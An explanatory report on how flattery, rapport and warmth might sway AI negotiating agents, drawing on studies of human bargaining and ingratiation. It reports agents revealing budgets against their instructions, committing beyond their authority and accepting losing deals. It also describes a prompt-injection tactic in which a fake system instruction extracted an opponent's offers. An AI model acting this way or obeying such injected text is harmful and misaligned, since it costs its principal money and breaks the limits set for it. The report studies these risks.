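# How counterparties can win over AI negotiating agents through flattery and rapport

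## What an AI negotiating agent does and what a friendly counterparty can gain

An AI negotiating agent is software that bargains over prices or contract terms for a person or an organisation, its principal. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue the text it is given. The other side in the talks, the counterparty, may be a person or another agent. The two sides usually exchange ordinary sentences, so besides making offers, the counterparty can praise the agent, sympathise with its difficult job or chat about the weekend. Salespeople have long used friendliness to get better terms out of human buyers, and they can try the same with an agent. If it works, the principal gets a worse deal, often without having seen the conversation.

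Large companies began with routine supplier contracts. In 2022, Walmart used a system from the firm Pactum to renegotiate with suppliers because its human buyers could not negotiate with each one individually (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*). Pactum later reported simultaneous talks with 2,000 suppliers and average savings of 3%, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that Maersk and Vodafone now also use AI negotiators for supplier deals. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) adds Boeing and BP, along with FishBargain, an agent that haggles for individual sellers on the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu. Car buyers in the United States can use automated negotiation from CarEdge (Kern, 2026, *Anthropic's AI Debate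 Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*).

These agents differ in how much they may do without human approval. The data company Cribl uses one that reads its contracts and drafts emails asking vendors for lower prices, The Information reports. The AI developer xAI has a procurement agent, Haggle Bot, that plans negotiations and writes the messages, but a person approves each one before it goes to a vendor, according to xAI's *Setting Grok Bot loose on procurement*. On Amazon's software marketplace, companies can now give an agent a budget and let it buy without human approval, Shao (2026) reports in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*. This is buying rather than negotiating, but it shows firms letting agents commit money. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been asking law firms how agents should represent users in negotiations. Open questions include how often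 an agent should check back with its user and how wary it should be of an AI on the other side, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026).

### How the agent reads a negotiation

Before the negotiation, the principal or a developer writes private instructions in the system prompt, which the model receives before any other text. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) built such agents to haggle over real electronics, vehicles and houses. The buyer's agent received background facts (the retail price, the product's features and the buyer's budget), a goal (the lowest possible price), a constraint (reject anything above the budget) and guidelines on conduct, including not to reveal the budget unless necessary. The seller's agent received matching instructions, with the wholesale cost in place of the budget.

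The buyer's agent then opened by expressing interest and naming a price. The seller's agent replied with its own price, and the two continued taking turns, each responding to the other's messages. After each round, another model, GPT-4o, identified the latest price and judged whether the buyer had accepted, rejected or wanted to continue. Talks that reached 30 rounds without a decision counted as rejections. Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an office marketplace for employees' belongings, let agents bargain with even less structure.

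An instruction to "only accept the deal if it's within budget" and a counterparty's remark that the agent has been a pleasure to deal with both reach the model as text in the context it uses to generate its next reply. Markers show which text came from whom, and developers train models to give more weight to the principal's. This training produces a strong tendency but not a guarantee. A developer can add a check outside the model that blocks any price above the limit, but whether to accept a price below the limit still depends on the model.

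Both an agent's prompt and the conversation can affect how the two sides split the gains from a deal. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language-model agents over a supply contract. How patient the prompts described each side as being accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that their design could explain. When the researchers removed free text and let the agents exchange only structured numeric offers, the buyer's share of the gains with GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, while with some of Google's Gemini models the split moved towards the seller, even though the payoffs had not changed. This shows that language models do not bargain on the numbers alone, but the comparison does not isolate which words made the difference, and no one had told these agents to be charming.

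### What there is to win or lose

Each party to a negotiation has a reservation value, the point beyond which it does better to leave. This is the lowest price a seller should accept or the highest a buyer should pay. In a hypothetical sale of a second-hand microphone, the seller's reservation value is $60 and the buyer's is $100. Any price between the two leaves both sides better off than no deal. Negotiation researchers call this $40 range the zone of possible agreement.

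A party's surplus is the gap between the agreed terms and its own reservation value. If the seller will accept no less than $60 and the buyer will pay no more than $100, a price of $78 gives the seller a surplus of $18 and the buyer a surplus of $22. If the talks end without a deal, called an impasse, both have a surplus of zero. An impasse can still be the right result. In one condition, Zhu and colleagues gave buyers a budget 20% below the seller's wholesale cost, which left no zone of possible agreement, so the only correct move was to walk away.

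Negotiators normally don't know each other's limits. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test suite for negotiating agents, reproduces this. Both sides can see a product's average, lowest and highest past prices. Each agent also knows its own reservation price (its limit), but not the other side's reservation price, urgency or bargaining stance. Much of the skill in bargaining lies in guessing this hidden information, so if one side accidentally reveals its limit in conversation, that information is worth money to the other.

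Negotiation theorists call a deal like the microphone sale distributive because the two sides split a fixed sum, so each dollar one side gains is a dollar the other loses. Many negotiations cover several issues. Vaccaro and colleagues ran a large competition between AI negotiators that included a distributive chair sale, along with a lease and a job offer in which agents could trade concessions across issues. If the tenant cares most about the move-in date and the landlord about the length of the lease, each can give way on the issue that matters less to it, and both gain. Theorists call this log-rolling and the setting integrative. Integrative settings complicate the case against friendliness, since a relaxed conversation may be how the two sides find out what to trade. They also make a bad concession harder to spot, because an agent may have accepted a poor term on one issue in exchange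 for a good one on another.

### Friendly wording and other ways to move an agent

Ingratiation is behaviour meant to make someone like you so that they will favour you. Praise is the most obvious form, but agreeing with the other person's opinions or doing them a small favour can also work. Rapport is a mutual sense of ease and connection that two parties build over an exchange. It is an open question whether a language model can feel rapport, but it can write the way people do when they are getting on. Ordinary courtesy is not meant to win favour, and a supplier who says they hope the office move went well may want nothing in return.

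The agent sees only the message, and the same message could come from a flatterer or from someone with good manners. This report therefore uses "warmth" to mean friendly, sympathetic and sociable wording, whatever its motive. Vaccaro and colleagues define it similarly but add empathy for the other side's needs and interests. Warmth need not signal weakness or bad faith, and agents' own instructions sometimes call for it. xAI tells Haggle Bot to use a "warm tone, firm numbers", reasoning that the vendor's sales representative will have to argue the customer's case inside the vendor's company.

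Other tactics don't depend on tone. A seller who falsely claims a rival bid of $95 gives the agent bad information, and an agent that raises its offer in response reasons sensibly from a false premise. A threat changes the consequences of refusing.

Prompt injection is text from an outside party that a model wrongly treats as an instruction, and it doesn't depend on being liked. One agent in the MIT competition, named Inject+Voss, sent its counterparts what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from opening to final, and assured them that Inject+Voss would not see the answers. MIT Sloan reports that it did very well at claiming value. As Walsh explains in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, the trick works because developers design language models to follow instructions. A human negotiator would probably recognise the request as improper.

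Real messages mix warmth and information. A buyer who writes that her daughter would be thrilled with the microphone is being warm, but she also reveals that she wants it badly. If the seller's agent then holds its price, it may be responding to the information rather than the charm.

### What a won-over agent can cost its principal

The most ordinary loss is a worse price within the permitted range. The agent breaks no rule but stops bargaining too soon. Zhu and colleagues observed this without any flattery. When the budget was at or above the retail price, buyer agents tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell below the budget, even though their instructions were to get the lowest price possible. The average discount differed by nearly nine percentage points between the budget levels with the largest and smallest discounts. An agent that treats any affordable price as good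 enough may not need much encouragement from a pleasant seller to accept one.

An agent can also disclose what it should have kept private. In the same experiments, many buyer agents readily revealed their budget when the seller asked for it early on, despite the guideline against doing so. The sellers then set their offers at that figure, sometimes above the list price, and the buyers accepted without objection. A counterparty may not use what it learned until much later, such as at the next renewal, so the conversation can look entirely successful at the time.

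An agent can also exceed its authority. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) gives the example of a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone and whose agent committed to $900. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, agents on the small model Qwen2.5-7B went over budget at an overall rate of 11.76% and those on GPT-3.5 at 6.25%, with the other seven models below 5%. All of these models are now old. Limits on authority can cover more than price. For example, Haggle Bot's instructions forbid it to sign, subscribe or make any binding commitment, whatever the terms.

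The last kind of loss is accepting a bad deal instead of walking away, which can happen well within the agent's authority. A budget caps spending, while a reservation value depends on the principal's alternatives. A buyer with a $1,200 budget should not pay $1,100 for a laptop that every shop sells for $1,000. Liang and Xu counted the clearest cases, contracts that lost money for one of the parties. The least capable tier of models accepted such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6% and the flagship models in none. Strong models, then, seldom accept outright losses when no one is trying to influence them. If charm does affect them, the loss is more likely to be a few dollars within the zone of possible agreement, where the deal would still pass a profit check.

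### The warmth effect

Because agents make all these errors in neutral conversations as well, a poor result after a friendly chat proves little. The useful quantity is a difference:

warmth effect = expected surplus under neutral wording − expected surplus under warm wording

Both terms refer to the principal's surplus. The counterparty's offers and factual claims must be the same in both conditions. A positive number means warm wording cost the principal money.

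In the invented microphone example, suppose an agent is bargaining for the buyer. The seller follows a fixed script, asking for $96, then $90, then $84, then $78. When the script is neutral in tone, the agent holds out for the last price and closes at $78. When the seller makes the same offers but praises the agent's patience and good judgement, the agent accepts at $84. The buyer's surplus falls from $22 to $16, and the seller gains the difference. The warmth effect is therefore $6, or 15% of the $40 zone.

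Expected surplus is an average over many runs, since a model may answer the same message differently each time. Each impasse counts as zero, so expected surplus equals the probability of a deal multiplied by the average surplus when there is one. Warmth can raise one of these and lower the other. Suppose that the neutral script led to a deal in only 70% of runs and the warm script in all of them. The buyer's expected surplus would be 0.7 × $22 = $15.40 under neutral wording and $16 under warm wording, a warmth effect of −$0.60. Flattery would leave the buyer slightly better off on average, even though each completed deal was $6 worse. Reports of the warmth effect should therefore also give the deal rate and the average surplus per deal, so that readers can tell changes in the number of deals from changes in their terms.

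The formula does not capture disclosure at all when the seller follows a fixed script, so leaked limits need to be counted separately. An agent might reveal its $100 limit in reply to a compliment, and the next asking price would still be $84 because the script cannot react. A live seller would have raised the price again after learning the limit.

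## How flattery works on people and when they discount it

Research on flattery goes back to the social psychologist Edward Jones, whose 1964 book *Ingratiation* described four ways to make oneself liked: praising the other person, agreeing with their opinions, doing them favours, and presenting oneself favourably. A supplier might admire how well a buyer knows the market, agree with her complaints about shipping companies, send her a useful report, or joke about how bad he is at spreadsheets.

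Jones thought that ingratiators usually want something specific, such as a raise, a loan or a good grade. But much ingratiation is unconscious, according to Roos Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, so a supplier can sincerely believe that he and the buyer just get on well. The buyer has little reason to question this, because she is enjoying the conversation too.

Two principles named by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, author of *Influence*, help explain why flattery works. Under the liking principle, people say yes more readily to those they like, and under reciprocity, they feel they should return what others give them. A compliment can trigger both. In *Too Naïve to Lead*, Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023) review earlier work and add that praise raises recipients' self-esteem and fits the good opinion most people already have of themselves, so recipients often fail to ask why they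 are being praised. The request that follows is then hard to refuse, because saying no feels uncomfortable at once, while the drawbacks of saying yes are uncertain and come later. A purchasing manager has another reason to give way, since she receives the compliment while her employer pays for the concession.

Flatterers face a problem that psychologists call the ingratiator's dilemma. The more someone stands to gain from being liked, the more reason he has to flatter, and the easier it is to guess his motive. A buyer may believe a colleague with nothing at stake who tells her she is a brilliant negotiator, but she will probably discount the same praise from a supplier who is asking her to accept a 6% price rise.

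Jones suggested ways around this. A flatterer can criticise the target for weaknesses she knows she has before praising a quality she is unsure of, or disagree with her about something trivial before agreeing on something she cares about. Main (2004), in *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions*, tried something similar on real shoppers by putting a negative remark before the compliment, which made their response only slightly more positive.

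### How large the effect is

*Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) is a meta-analysis that pooled the results of existing experiments. It found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people rated someone's performance and a significantly stronger effect on how much they liked that person. This difference matters in a negotiation because a buyer can grow fond of a supplier and still think the price is too high.

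*Political Skills which Increase Income*, an annotated bibliography of research on career success, breaks down Gordon's results from 69 studies by tactic. It reports them as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

| Tactic | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|
| Praise | 0.31 |
| Agreeing with the target's opinions | 0.23 |
| Self-presentation, all forms together | 0.15 |
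| Mixed or unspecified tactics | 0.10 |
| Doing favours | 0.05 |

If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.31 means that the average flatterer was rated higher than about 62% of the people who did not flatter, compared with 50% if flattery had no effect. The average for self-presentation combines very different effects: 0.77 for modesty, 0.59 for apologising for poor performance, and −0.17 for self-promotion, which lowered ratings. Each of these figures rests on only some of the 69 studies. Favours had almost no effect, which seems to count against the reciprocity principle, although someone who feels indebted might repay a favour with another favour rather than a higher rating.

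Gordon's studies measured what people thought of the ingratiator, so these numbers can't be converted into money. A buyer who concedes on price gives up part of her employer's surplus, while someone who gives a kind rating gives up nothing.

According to *Political Skills which Increase Income*, ingratiation worked less well when targets recognised it, but it usually still worked a little. Laboratory studies found much larger effects than studies in workplaces and other natural settings, where the average effect was negative. A comment below the article points out that the setting no longer made a significant difference once Gordon took into account how obvious the ingratiation was. Flattery may therefore fail more often in real life because people can see through it more easily there. Unlike strangers in a laboratory, colleagues know how the flatterer usually behaves and notice a sudden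 change.

Chad Higgins and colleagues later reviewed 23 studies and found more favourable results for ingratiation at work. Its correlation with career success was 0.23, close to the 0.26 for rational argument. But a correlation can't show that ingratiation helped anyone's career, since people who are doing well may find it easier to be pleasant to their bosses.

Gordon also found that ratings depended on whether the rater had received the flattery or only watched it. According to Vonk, onlookers usually notice quickly what the ingratiator is doing, while targets are less suspicious.

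### How people see through flattery

Consumer researchers have studied what happens when the target does notice. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders. Most people build up persuasion knowledge by hearing sales pitches and trying to persuade others. This knowledge consists of beliefs about what persuaders want, which tactics they use, how well those tactics work and how to handle them.

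Suppose a supplier opens a renewal call by telling the buyer that she is the sharpest negotiator he deals with. At first she hears a compliment. Then she recognises a sales tactic, wonders why he is using it a week before the contract expires, and infers that he wants to keep his price up. The remark now means something different to her, and she adjusts what she thinks of the supplier and his offer. Friestad and Wright call this the change-of-meaning principle, as *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)* explains.

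In the model, targets have goals of their own and use what they know to pursue them, so the buyer does not have to respond by resisting. She might thank the supplier and repeat her price. She might also conclude that he is worried about losing the account and ask for a bigger discount, so the flattery could cost him money.

However, people do not always use this knowledge. *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge* (Campbell and Kirmani, 2000) examines when they do, using scenes in which a salesperson flatters a customer. The compliment came either before the purchase, when the salesperson still had a sale to make, or afterwards, when a motive was harder to see. The study also compared customers with onlookers, who have more attention to spare because they don't have to hold a conversation or decide what to buy.

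When the salesperson complimented customers before the purchase, both customers and onlookers suspected a motive and judged the salesperson less sincere. When the compliment came after the purchase, the busy customers were less likely than the onlookers to become suspicious. Being busy therefore made customers less suspicious mainly when the motive took some effort to find.

Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)* explains this result. People automatically form the impression that a salesperson who says something nice is nice. Correcting that impression by considering what he might want takes effort, and a busy person may never do it. Further experiments supported this explanation. Busy customers became more suspicious of the salesperson when Campbell and Kirmani first got them thinking about ulterior motives, using material unrelated to shopping. Getting them to think about persuasion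 tactics in general did not have this effect. A customer can know that salespeople use compliments and still not consider what this salesperson wants.

Targets may also be less suspicious than onlookers because they enjoy praise and would like it to be true. Onlookers get none of that pleasure and may be jealous. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) ran four experiments on what people think when they see a salesperson flatter another customer's dress sense. HKUST (2016) reports that envy drove the onlookers' negative gut reactions.

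These explanations lead to different advice. A buyer who is merely short of attention should take a break before answering the supplier, but a break may not help a buyer who wants the compliment to be true, because she may spend the time enjoying it.

People can also be too suspicious of flattery. A salesperson who admires a customer's new coat after she has paid may simply like the coat. In Main's first study, people who read about shopping situations reacted to flattery after a purchase more negatively than the situation warranted, which Main calls the sinister attribution error. In a second study, customers in a real shop reacted about as badly to compliments after a purchase as to compliments before it. Florida State University (2007) describes related research by Main, Dahl and Darke at a sunglasses kiosk. Sales clerks flattered some customers before they bought and others afterwards,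 and in a control experiment they made conversation instead. The 102 participants tended to distrust flattery by default.

This is hard to reconcile with Campbell and Kirmani's finding that busy customers weren't suspicious of compliments made after a purchase. One possible reason is that customers at a real sales counter stay aware of the seller's motive even after they have paid. The motive is even clearer in a negotiation, because each side knows the other wants better terms.

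### Flattery that works after people have dismissed it

Flattery may still affect people who notice it and distrust the flatterer. Chan and Sengupta tested this in earlier experiments with deliberately crude flattery. Participants read a department store leaflet that complimented them on their fashion sense (HKUST, 2010). The store could not have known anything about their clothes, and the leaflet was plainly meant to sell them more.

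Participants then rated the leaflet and the store. Some had only five seconds per question, meant to capture their immediate reaction, and others had no time limit. The hurried group rated both the leaflet and the store's sincerity much more favourably. Chan and Sengupta concluded that reading the praise automatically creates a positive feeling, which persists alongside the more critical opinion people form when they think about the store's motive.

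In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Of those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon. Of those who came back and chose three days later, 80% did. The researchers' explanation is that the critical opinion was harder to recall by then, while the good feeling remained. The same could happen to a buyer who hears a compliment on Monday and compares quotes on Thursday.

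When participants learned that the store had high prices and a limited range, their considered opinion of it fell, but their quick reactions stayed as favourable as before. Making people feel good about themselves beforehand weakened the flattery's effect. Participants who first wrote about one of their own good qualities gave the store lower quick ratings than those who had not. Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far* also reports that flattery had a stronger effect on people who had just written about something they wanted to change in themselves.

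Writing a few lines about their own good qualities changed how people responded, which fits better with the idea that people respond to praise because they want to think well of themselves. If hurried people sounded generous about everything only because five seconds is too short to form a criticism, the writing should have made no difference.

The experiments have clear limits as evidence about bargaining. One study used 55 students, according to HKUST's research magazine, so the direction of the results deserves more weight than the exact percentages. A coupon is also free, whereas a buyer choosing between suppliers usually has their prices in front of her and may have to justify her choice to someone else.

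Other research has found the same split between what people think of a flatterer and how they respond. In a 2023 experiment, *Sincere praise and flattery*, participants received sincere praise, flattery or neutral feedback from faces on a screen. They could tell flattery from sincere praise. Flattery made them less happy than sincere praise but happier than neutral feedback, and they liked the flattering face better than the neutral one. People who generally sought praise distinguished less between the flattering and sincere faces.

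*Sales and sincerity* (2008) came closer to measuring a concession. It studied word-of-mouth marketing, in which people recommend products to others, sometimes for money. The researchers prompted participants to think of the exchange in terms of either friendship or business. Those who thought of friendship found the recommender less sincere but were more willing to do what he suggested. Asking a buyer whether she trusts a charming supplier may therefore be a poor way to predict what she will agree to.

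Flattery can work on people even when it comes from a computer. *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson* summarises research by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass in which people liked a computer more, and performed better, after it praised them than after it criticised them or gave no feedback. The paper also describes a study in which only people with a lot of computer experience reacted to a computer's flattery as they would to a person's.

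### When people resist

Later research has mostly supported the idea that people resist persuasion more when they see the persuader's motive. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis by Martin Eisend and Farid Tarrahi, covers more than 25 years of studies. In most of them, persuasion knowledge made people more defensive and less favourable towards marketers, though the findings varied considerably. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, by Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, combined 61 papers on pointing the motive out by telling readers or viewers that a company has paid for what they are seeing. These disclosures made people think less well of the brand.

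*Beyond Skepticism*, a set of four studies by Mathew Isaac and Kent Grayson, found that thinking about persuasion can also make people trust a seller more, if they find the tactic credible. For example, an experienced buyer will recognise that a supplier who offers to put every promise in the contract is trying to win them over. The buyer may still think better of the supplier for it, because a dishonest supplier would be less likely to make the offer.

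People also need time and attention to think about motives. *Regulatory Focus and the Use of Persuasion Knowledge* notes that they are more likely to use what they know about persuasion when they have the motivation, ability and opportunity to process information carefully. In *Sales and sincerity*, telling people that the person recommending a product had a financial motive improved their opinion of him, presumably because he seemed honest, but only when they could give the conversation their full attention.

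A busy buyer can have a colleague check the correspondence, since the colleague has received no compliments and has no reply to write. Across seven main studies and six supplementary ones, with 4,612 participants in total, Rogers and colleagues found that people who saw a leader do favours for flatterers often decided that the leader was naive. They also thought the leader less competent and the organisation less fair. A buyer who expects her manager to read the emails therefore has a personal reason to be careful. However, the manager may mistake an ordinary pleasantry for manipulation.

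Experience helps because people can only recognise tactics they have learned about. The first time a supplier calls a buyer his favourite customer, she may be pleased. After she has heard it from four suppliers, always in the month before a renewal, she recognises it as a sales tactic. But most of the evidence for persuasion knowledge comes from advertising, and Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, argue that researchers should look beyond advertising. An advertisement cannot respond to a buyer or build rapport over several weeks of calls, so experience with them may not prepare people well for a friendly negotiator.

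Experienced buyers can still fail to use what they know about flattery when they need it. Campbell and Kirmani's busy customers presumably knew how salespeople behave, but they didn't question the late compliment. Chan and Sengupta's participants recognized that the leaflet's flattery was insincere, yet most of them took the coupon three days later. A language model could likewise note in its reasoning that it is being flattered and still accept the flatterer's price.

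## What warmth and small talk do to deals between people

Bargaining experiments can show whether friendliness affects how much money people get, which ratings of liking can't. Researchers give two people the roles of buyer and seller, or union and employer, and record whether they agree and on what terms. The results seem to conflict. Pairs who get to know each other a little reach agreement more often, but a negotiator who writes warmly gets a worse price than one who writes firmly.

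### Rapport and reaching agreement

Drolet and Morris (2000), in *Rapport in Conflict Resolution*, had 134 business students act out a strike at a small steel firm. On each simulated day, union and management wrote wage offers on slips of paper, and the strike ended when the offers overlapped. From the third day on, the strike cost both sides money, so a pair did best by compromising quickly. The students could not speak. Some pairs sat face to face, while others sat side by side and were told not to look at each other.

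The face-to-face pairs settled after 8.2 days on average and the side-by-side pairs after 12.9. Wages hardly differed, at $10.53 and $10.56 an hour. Seeing the other person saved both sides money, but it didn't make management more generous to the union.

A second experiment measured rapport directly. Pairs of students who had never met talked for a few minutes about good experiences at Stanford, either in person or over an intercom. They then separated and played an unexpected game for money, in which each player chose to cooperate or compete. Each earned $6 if both cooperated and $3 if both competed. If only one competed, that player earned $9 and the other $1. Both players cooperated in 7 of the 11 pairs who had met in person, but in only 2 of the 10 who had talked over the intercom.

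To measure rapport, Drolet and Morris combined the students' own reports with ratings from two judges, who watched silent videos for matching postures and gestures. Differences in rapport accounted for the effect of meeting in person, but good mood did not. Students who had met in person were also not significantly more likely to expect cooperation from their partner. With only 21 pairs, though, a few different choices would have changed the result considerably.

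Personal contact does not always produce rapport. Drolet and Morris also describe earlier experiments that encouraged competition. In these experiments, pairs who could see each other did worse together than pairs separated by a barrier, and they were more likely to try to stare each other down.

### Small talk before an email negotiation

Email removes faces and voices, so it is a closer comparison for AI agents that negotiate in text. In *Long and Short Routes to Success in Electronically-Mediated Negotiations*, Moore, Kurtzberg and colleagues (1999) varied whether email negotiators came from the same university and whether they exchanged personal information. Pairs from different universities who exchanged no personal information were more likely to end in an impasse.

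Morris, Nadler and colleagues found in *Schmooze or Lose* (2002) that people share less about themselves by email than in person. In a 2000 working paper, Morris and colleagues reported that email negotiators made more complex offers covering several issues but asked fewer of the clarifying questions that prevent misunderstandings. In another experiment, the researchers had half of the pairs chat on the phone before emailing. Those pairs felt more rapport and got better economic results. They also planned to be more trusting, but they did not lower their ambitions.

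In *Legal Negotiation and Communication Technology*, Nadler (2003) paired law students at Northwestern with law students at Duke and gave them a week to negotiate the sale of a company car by email. Of the 72 pairs, 35 first had a phone call of five to ten minutes in which they could talk about anything except the deal. Three of these pairs (8.6%) failed to agree, compared with 14 of the 37 pairs who had no call (37.8%). Nadler writes that small talk made agreement over four times as likely, but the agreement rate rose by about half, from 62% to 91%. It was the failure rate that was over four times as high without the call.

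Nine of the 14 negotiations that failed without a call ended with an open offer that would have left both sides better off than no deal. Some of these students had come to suspect each other. One buyer accused the seller of doing nothing but complain and blame his clients, and she had to assure him she was not trying to take advantage of him.

Small talk also changed what people disclosed. Students who had spoken on the phone told the other side which issues mattered most to them in 17.9% of their messages, compared with 10.2% for the rest. They mentioned their alternatives to the deal less often, in 12.3% of messages compared with 18.1%. Nadler treats these mentions as veiled threats to walk away.

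Sharing priorities was useful here because the car deal covered several issues. A pair who split the difference on everything would earn 21,600 points between them, less than the 24,000 they would get by walking away. The best deal was worth 30,000. To do better than walking away, they had to discover, for example, that the seller cared most about the financing and the buyer about the warranty.

Pairs with a call averaged 27,943 points, including impasses, and pairs without one averaged 26,703. If each impasse counts as 24,000 points, the completed deals averaged about 28,300 in both groups. The call therefore led to more deals without raising their average score. Nadler reports only joint scores, so her results can't show whether one side gained at the other's expense.

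### Warm wording and the price

In these experiments, both people took part in the friendly conversation, but a flatterer may be the only one trying to be friendly. Jeong, Minson and colleagues (2019) tested one-sided warmth in *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive* by telling buyers to be either "warm and friendly" or "tough and firm" while making the same opening offer.

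They first asked people online to write warm or tough messages to someone selling a used iPhone. The warm messages contained more greetings, thanks, indirect requests and qualifying phrases. The tough ones were shorter and more often contradicted the seller or gave a blunt command. The researchers used these features to write messages for a field experiment on Craigslist, the classified-ads site. Posing as a buyer named Riley Johnson, they offered 775 iPhone sellers 80% of the asking price.

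Sellers were about as likely to lower their price after a warm message (31.5%) as after a tough one (30.5%). But those who did gave the tough buyer 75% of the discount he had asked for and the warm buyer only 66%. Jeong and colleagues put the difference at $35 per phone, which looks too high. The average phone cost $435, so the buyer was asking for about $87 off, and nine percentage points of $87 is about $8.

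The difference was larger in a laboratory experiment in which 70 pairs haggled over an antique sugar bowl by online chat. Every buyer opened at $250. Warm buyers paid $397 on average and tough buyers $347. Buyers earned a bonus for paying less than $500 and sellers for getting more than $300, so the extra $50 was a quarter of the $200 they were dividing. Sellers who dealt with warm buyers earned about twice the bonus of those who dealt with tough ones.

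The gap appeared almost at once, when sellers countered the warm $250 offer with $471 and the tough one with $414. They replied more politely to warm messages at first but did not offer a lower price in return.

Jeong and colleagues suggest that politeness makes a buyer sound dependent on the seller. A buyer who says hello, thanks the seller and asks whether the price could possibly come down a little sounds like someone with no other options. Outside raters judged the warm buyers' opening messages much less dominant, although the researchers did not ask the sellers themselves.

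Most people expect a warm message to get a buyer a better price than a tough one. In a further study, 144 people saw pairs of these opening messages, one warm and one tough, and earned money for guessing which buyer had got the better price. They were right 33% of the time when they chose the warm message and 73% of the time when they chose the tough one.

These experiments compared warm wording with tough wording and had no neutral condition. When people wrote the iPhone messages, 74% of those told to be warm said their messages were about as nice as what they would have written anyway, compared with 30% of those told to be tough. The price gap may therefore reflect the benefit of toughness more than any harm from ordinary friendliness. The warm messages were also mainly polite, and a buyer who confidently compliments the seller's taste in antiques might not sound needy.

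xAI advises its procurement agent to combine a warm tone with firm numbers, and the Craigslist experiment is still a fair test of that advice. Both messages included the same figure, and the warm one got a slightly smaller discount.

One of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, later faced accusations of data fraud in other research. Her three co-authors told Many Co-Authors, a project that records where the data in her joint papers came from, that she had not helped collect the data for any of these studies. In November 2023, one of them, Michael Yeomans, wrote that they were fully auditing the paper, starting from the raw data.

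### Anger, happiness and guessing the other side's limit

Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead (2004), in *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations*, studied how people respond to an opponent's emotions. The first experiment, which van Kleef (2004) describes in *Emotion in social conflict*, had 128 students sell a batch of mobile phones to a buyer they knew only through a computer, bargaining over the price, warranty and service contract. The buyer was in fact a program that made everyone the same six offers, raising its price from $115 to $125 per phone.

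After some rounds, the students saw a message that supposedly revealed the buyer's intentions and expressed anger, happiness or no emotion, depending on the condition. The offers were the same in every condition, so any difference in the students' concessions had to come from the messages.

As sellers, the students conceded more to the angry buyer than to the happy one. A second experiment confirmed that they were using the buyer's emotion to estimate his limit. A buyer who is pleased with an offer can probably afford to pay more, while an angry one may be close to walking out. The researchers had also considered that emotions can spread from buyer to seller, so a happy buyer might put the seller in a generous mood.

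*Are you talking to me?!* (Steinel, van Kleef and Harinck, 2008) reports that students who faced an angry buyer became angry themselves, but their anger did not determine what they offered. They gave way because they thought standing firm would put the deal at risk.

### Why both results can be true

Rapport makes people less suspicious and more willing to say what they want, which helps when they might otherwise face a long strike or miss a trade. Friendliness had little to improve in the sugar bowl sale, because only 3 of the 70 pairs failed to agree and there were no other terms to trade against the price. But the seller could still take it as a sign that the buyer would probably pay more.

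Drolet and Morris describe later work in which a pair's rapport correlated with how much they gained together, while differences in dominance correlated with how they divided the gains. Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern between AI agents.

Jeong and colleagues suggest that a warm negotiator could help create more value but still get a smaller share of it, which they leave for future research. A rough calculation shows how the two effects might balance. Suppose a buyer's friendliness raises the chance of a deal from 62% to 91%, as the phone call did for Nadler's students, but also raises the price from $347 to $397, as warm wording did for the sugar bowl. The buyer would pay at most $500, and the seller would accept no less than $300.

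| | Chance of a deal | Price | Buyer's expected surplus | Seller's expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesslike buyer | 62% | $347 | $95 | $29 |
| Friendly buyer | 91% | $397 | $94 | $88 |

The friendly buyer almost breaks even, because the extra deals make up for the higher price. The seller's expected surplus triples, with a warmth effect of about −$59. These figures come from different experiments and only illustrate the trade-off, but they show that a counterparty's friendliness can benefit the other party.

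That could change if the friendly party is warm only at the beginning. Jeong and colleagues ask whether a negotiator might do best by starting friendly to gather information and then turning tough to claim a larger share. The students in Nadler's study revealed more about their priorities after a phone call, and a counterparty who planned to change tone could use such information against them.

But disclosure can also help the person who makes it. Nadler describes an experiment by Paul Paese and colleagues in which negotiators bargaining over a fixed sum truthfully revealed their best alternative. Their opponents conceded more, apparently because they took the honesty as a sign of good faith and felt they should reciprocate. A person who learns the other side's limit may therefore not exploit it, at least when the disclosure seems to be an act of trust.

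### How the deal feels

Negotiators care about more than the terms of a deal. Jared Curhan, Hillary Anger Elfenbein and Heng Xu (2006) introduced the name "subjective value" for how a party feels about a negotiation, and divided it into feelings about the terms, oneself, the process and the relationship with the other side. A buyer can pay too much and still feel respected and look forward to the next deal.

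Nadler's students who had made small talk on the phone felt less angry at the other side after the negotiation, rating their anger at 1.83 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.95 for those who had no call. They also trusted each other more as future colleagues or opponents, at 5.17 compared with 4.36 on the same kind of scale. Some of the difference presumably came from having reached a deal, since the group without a call had far more impasses.

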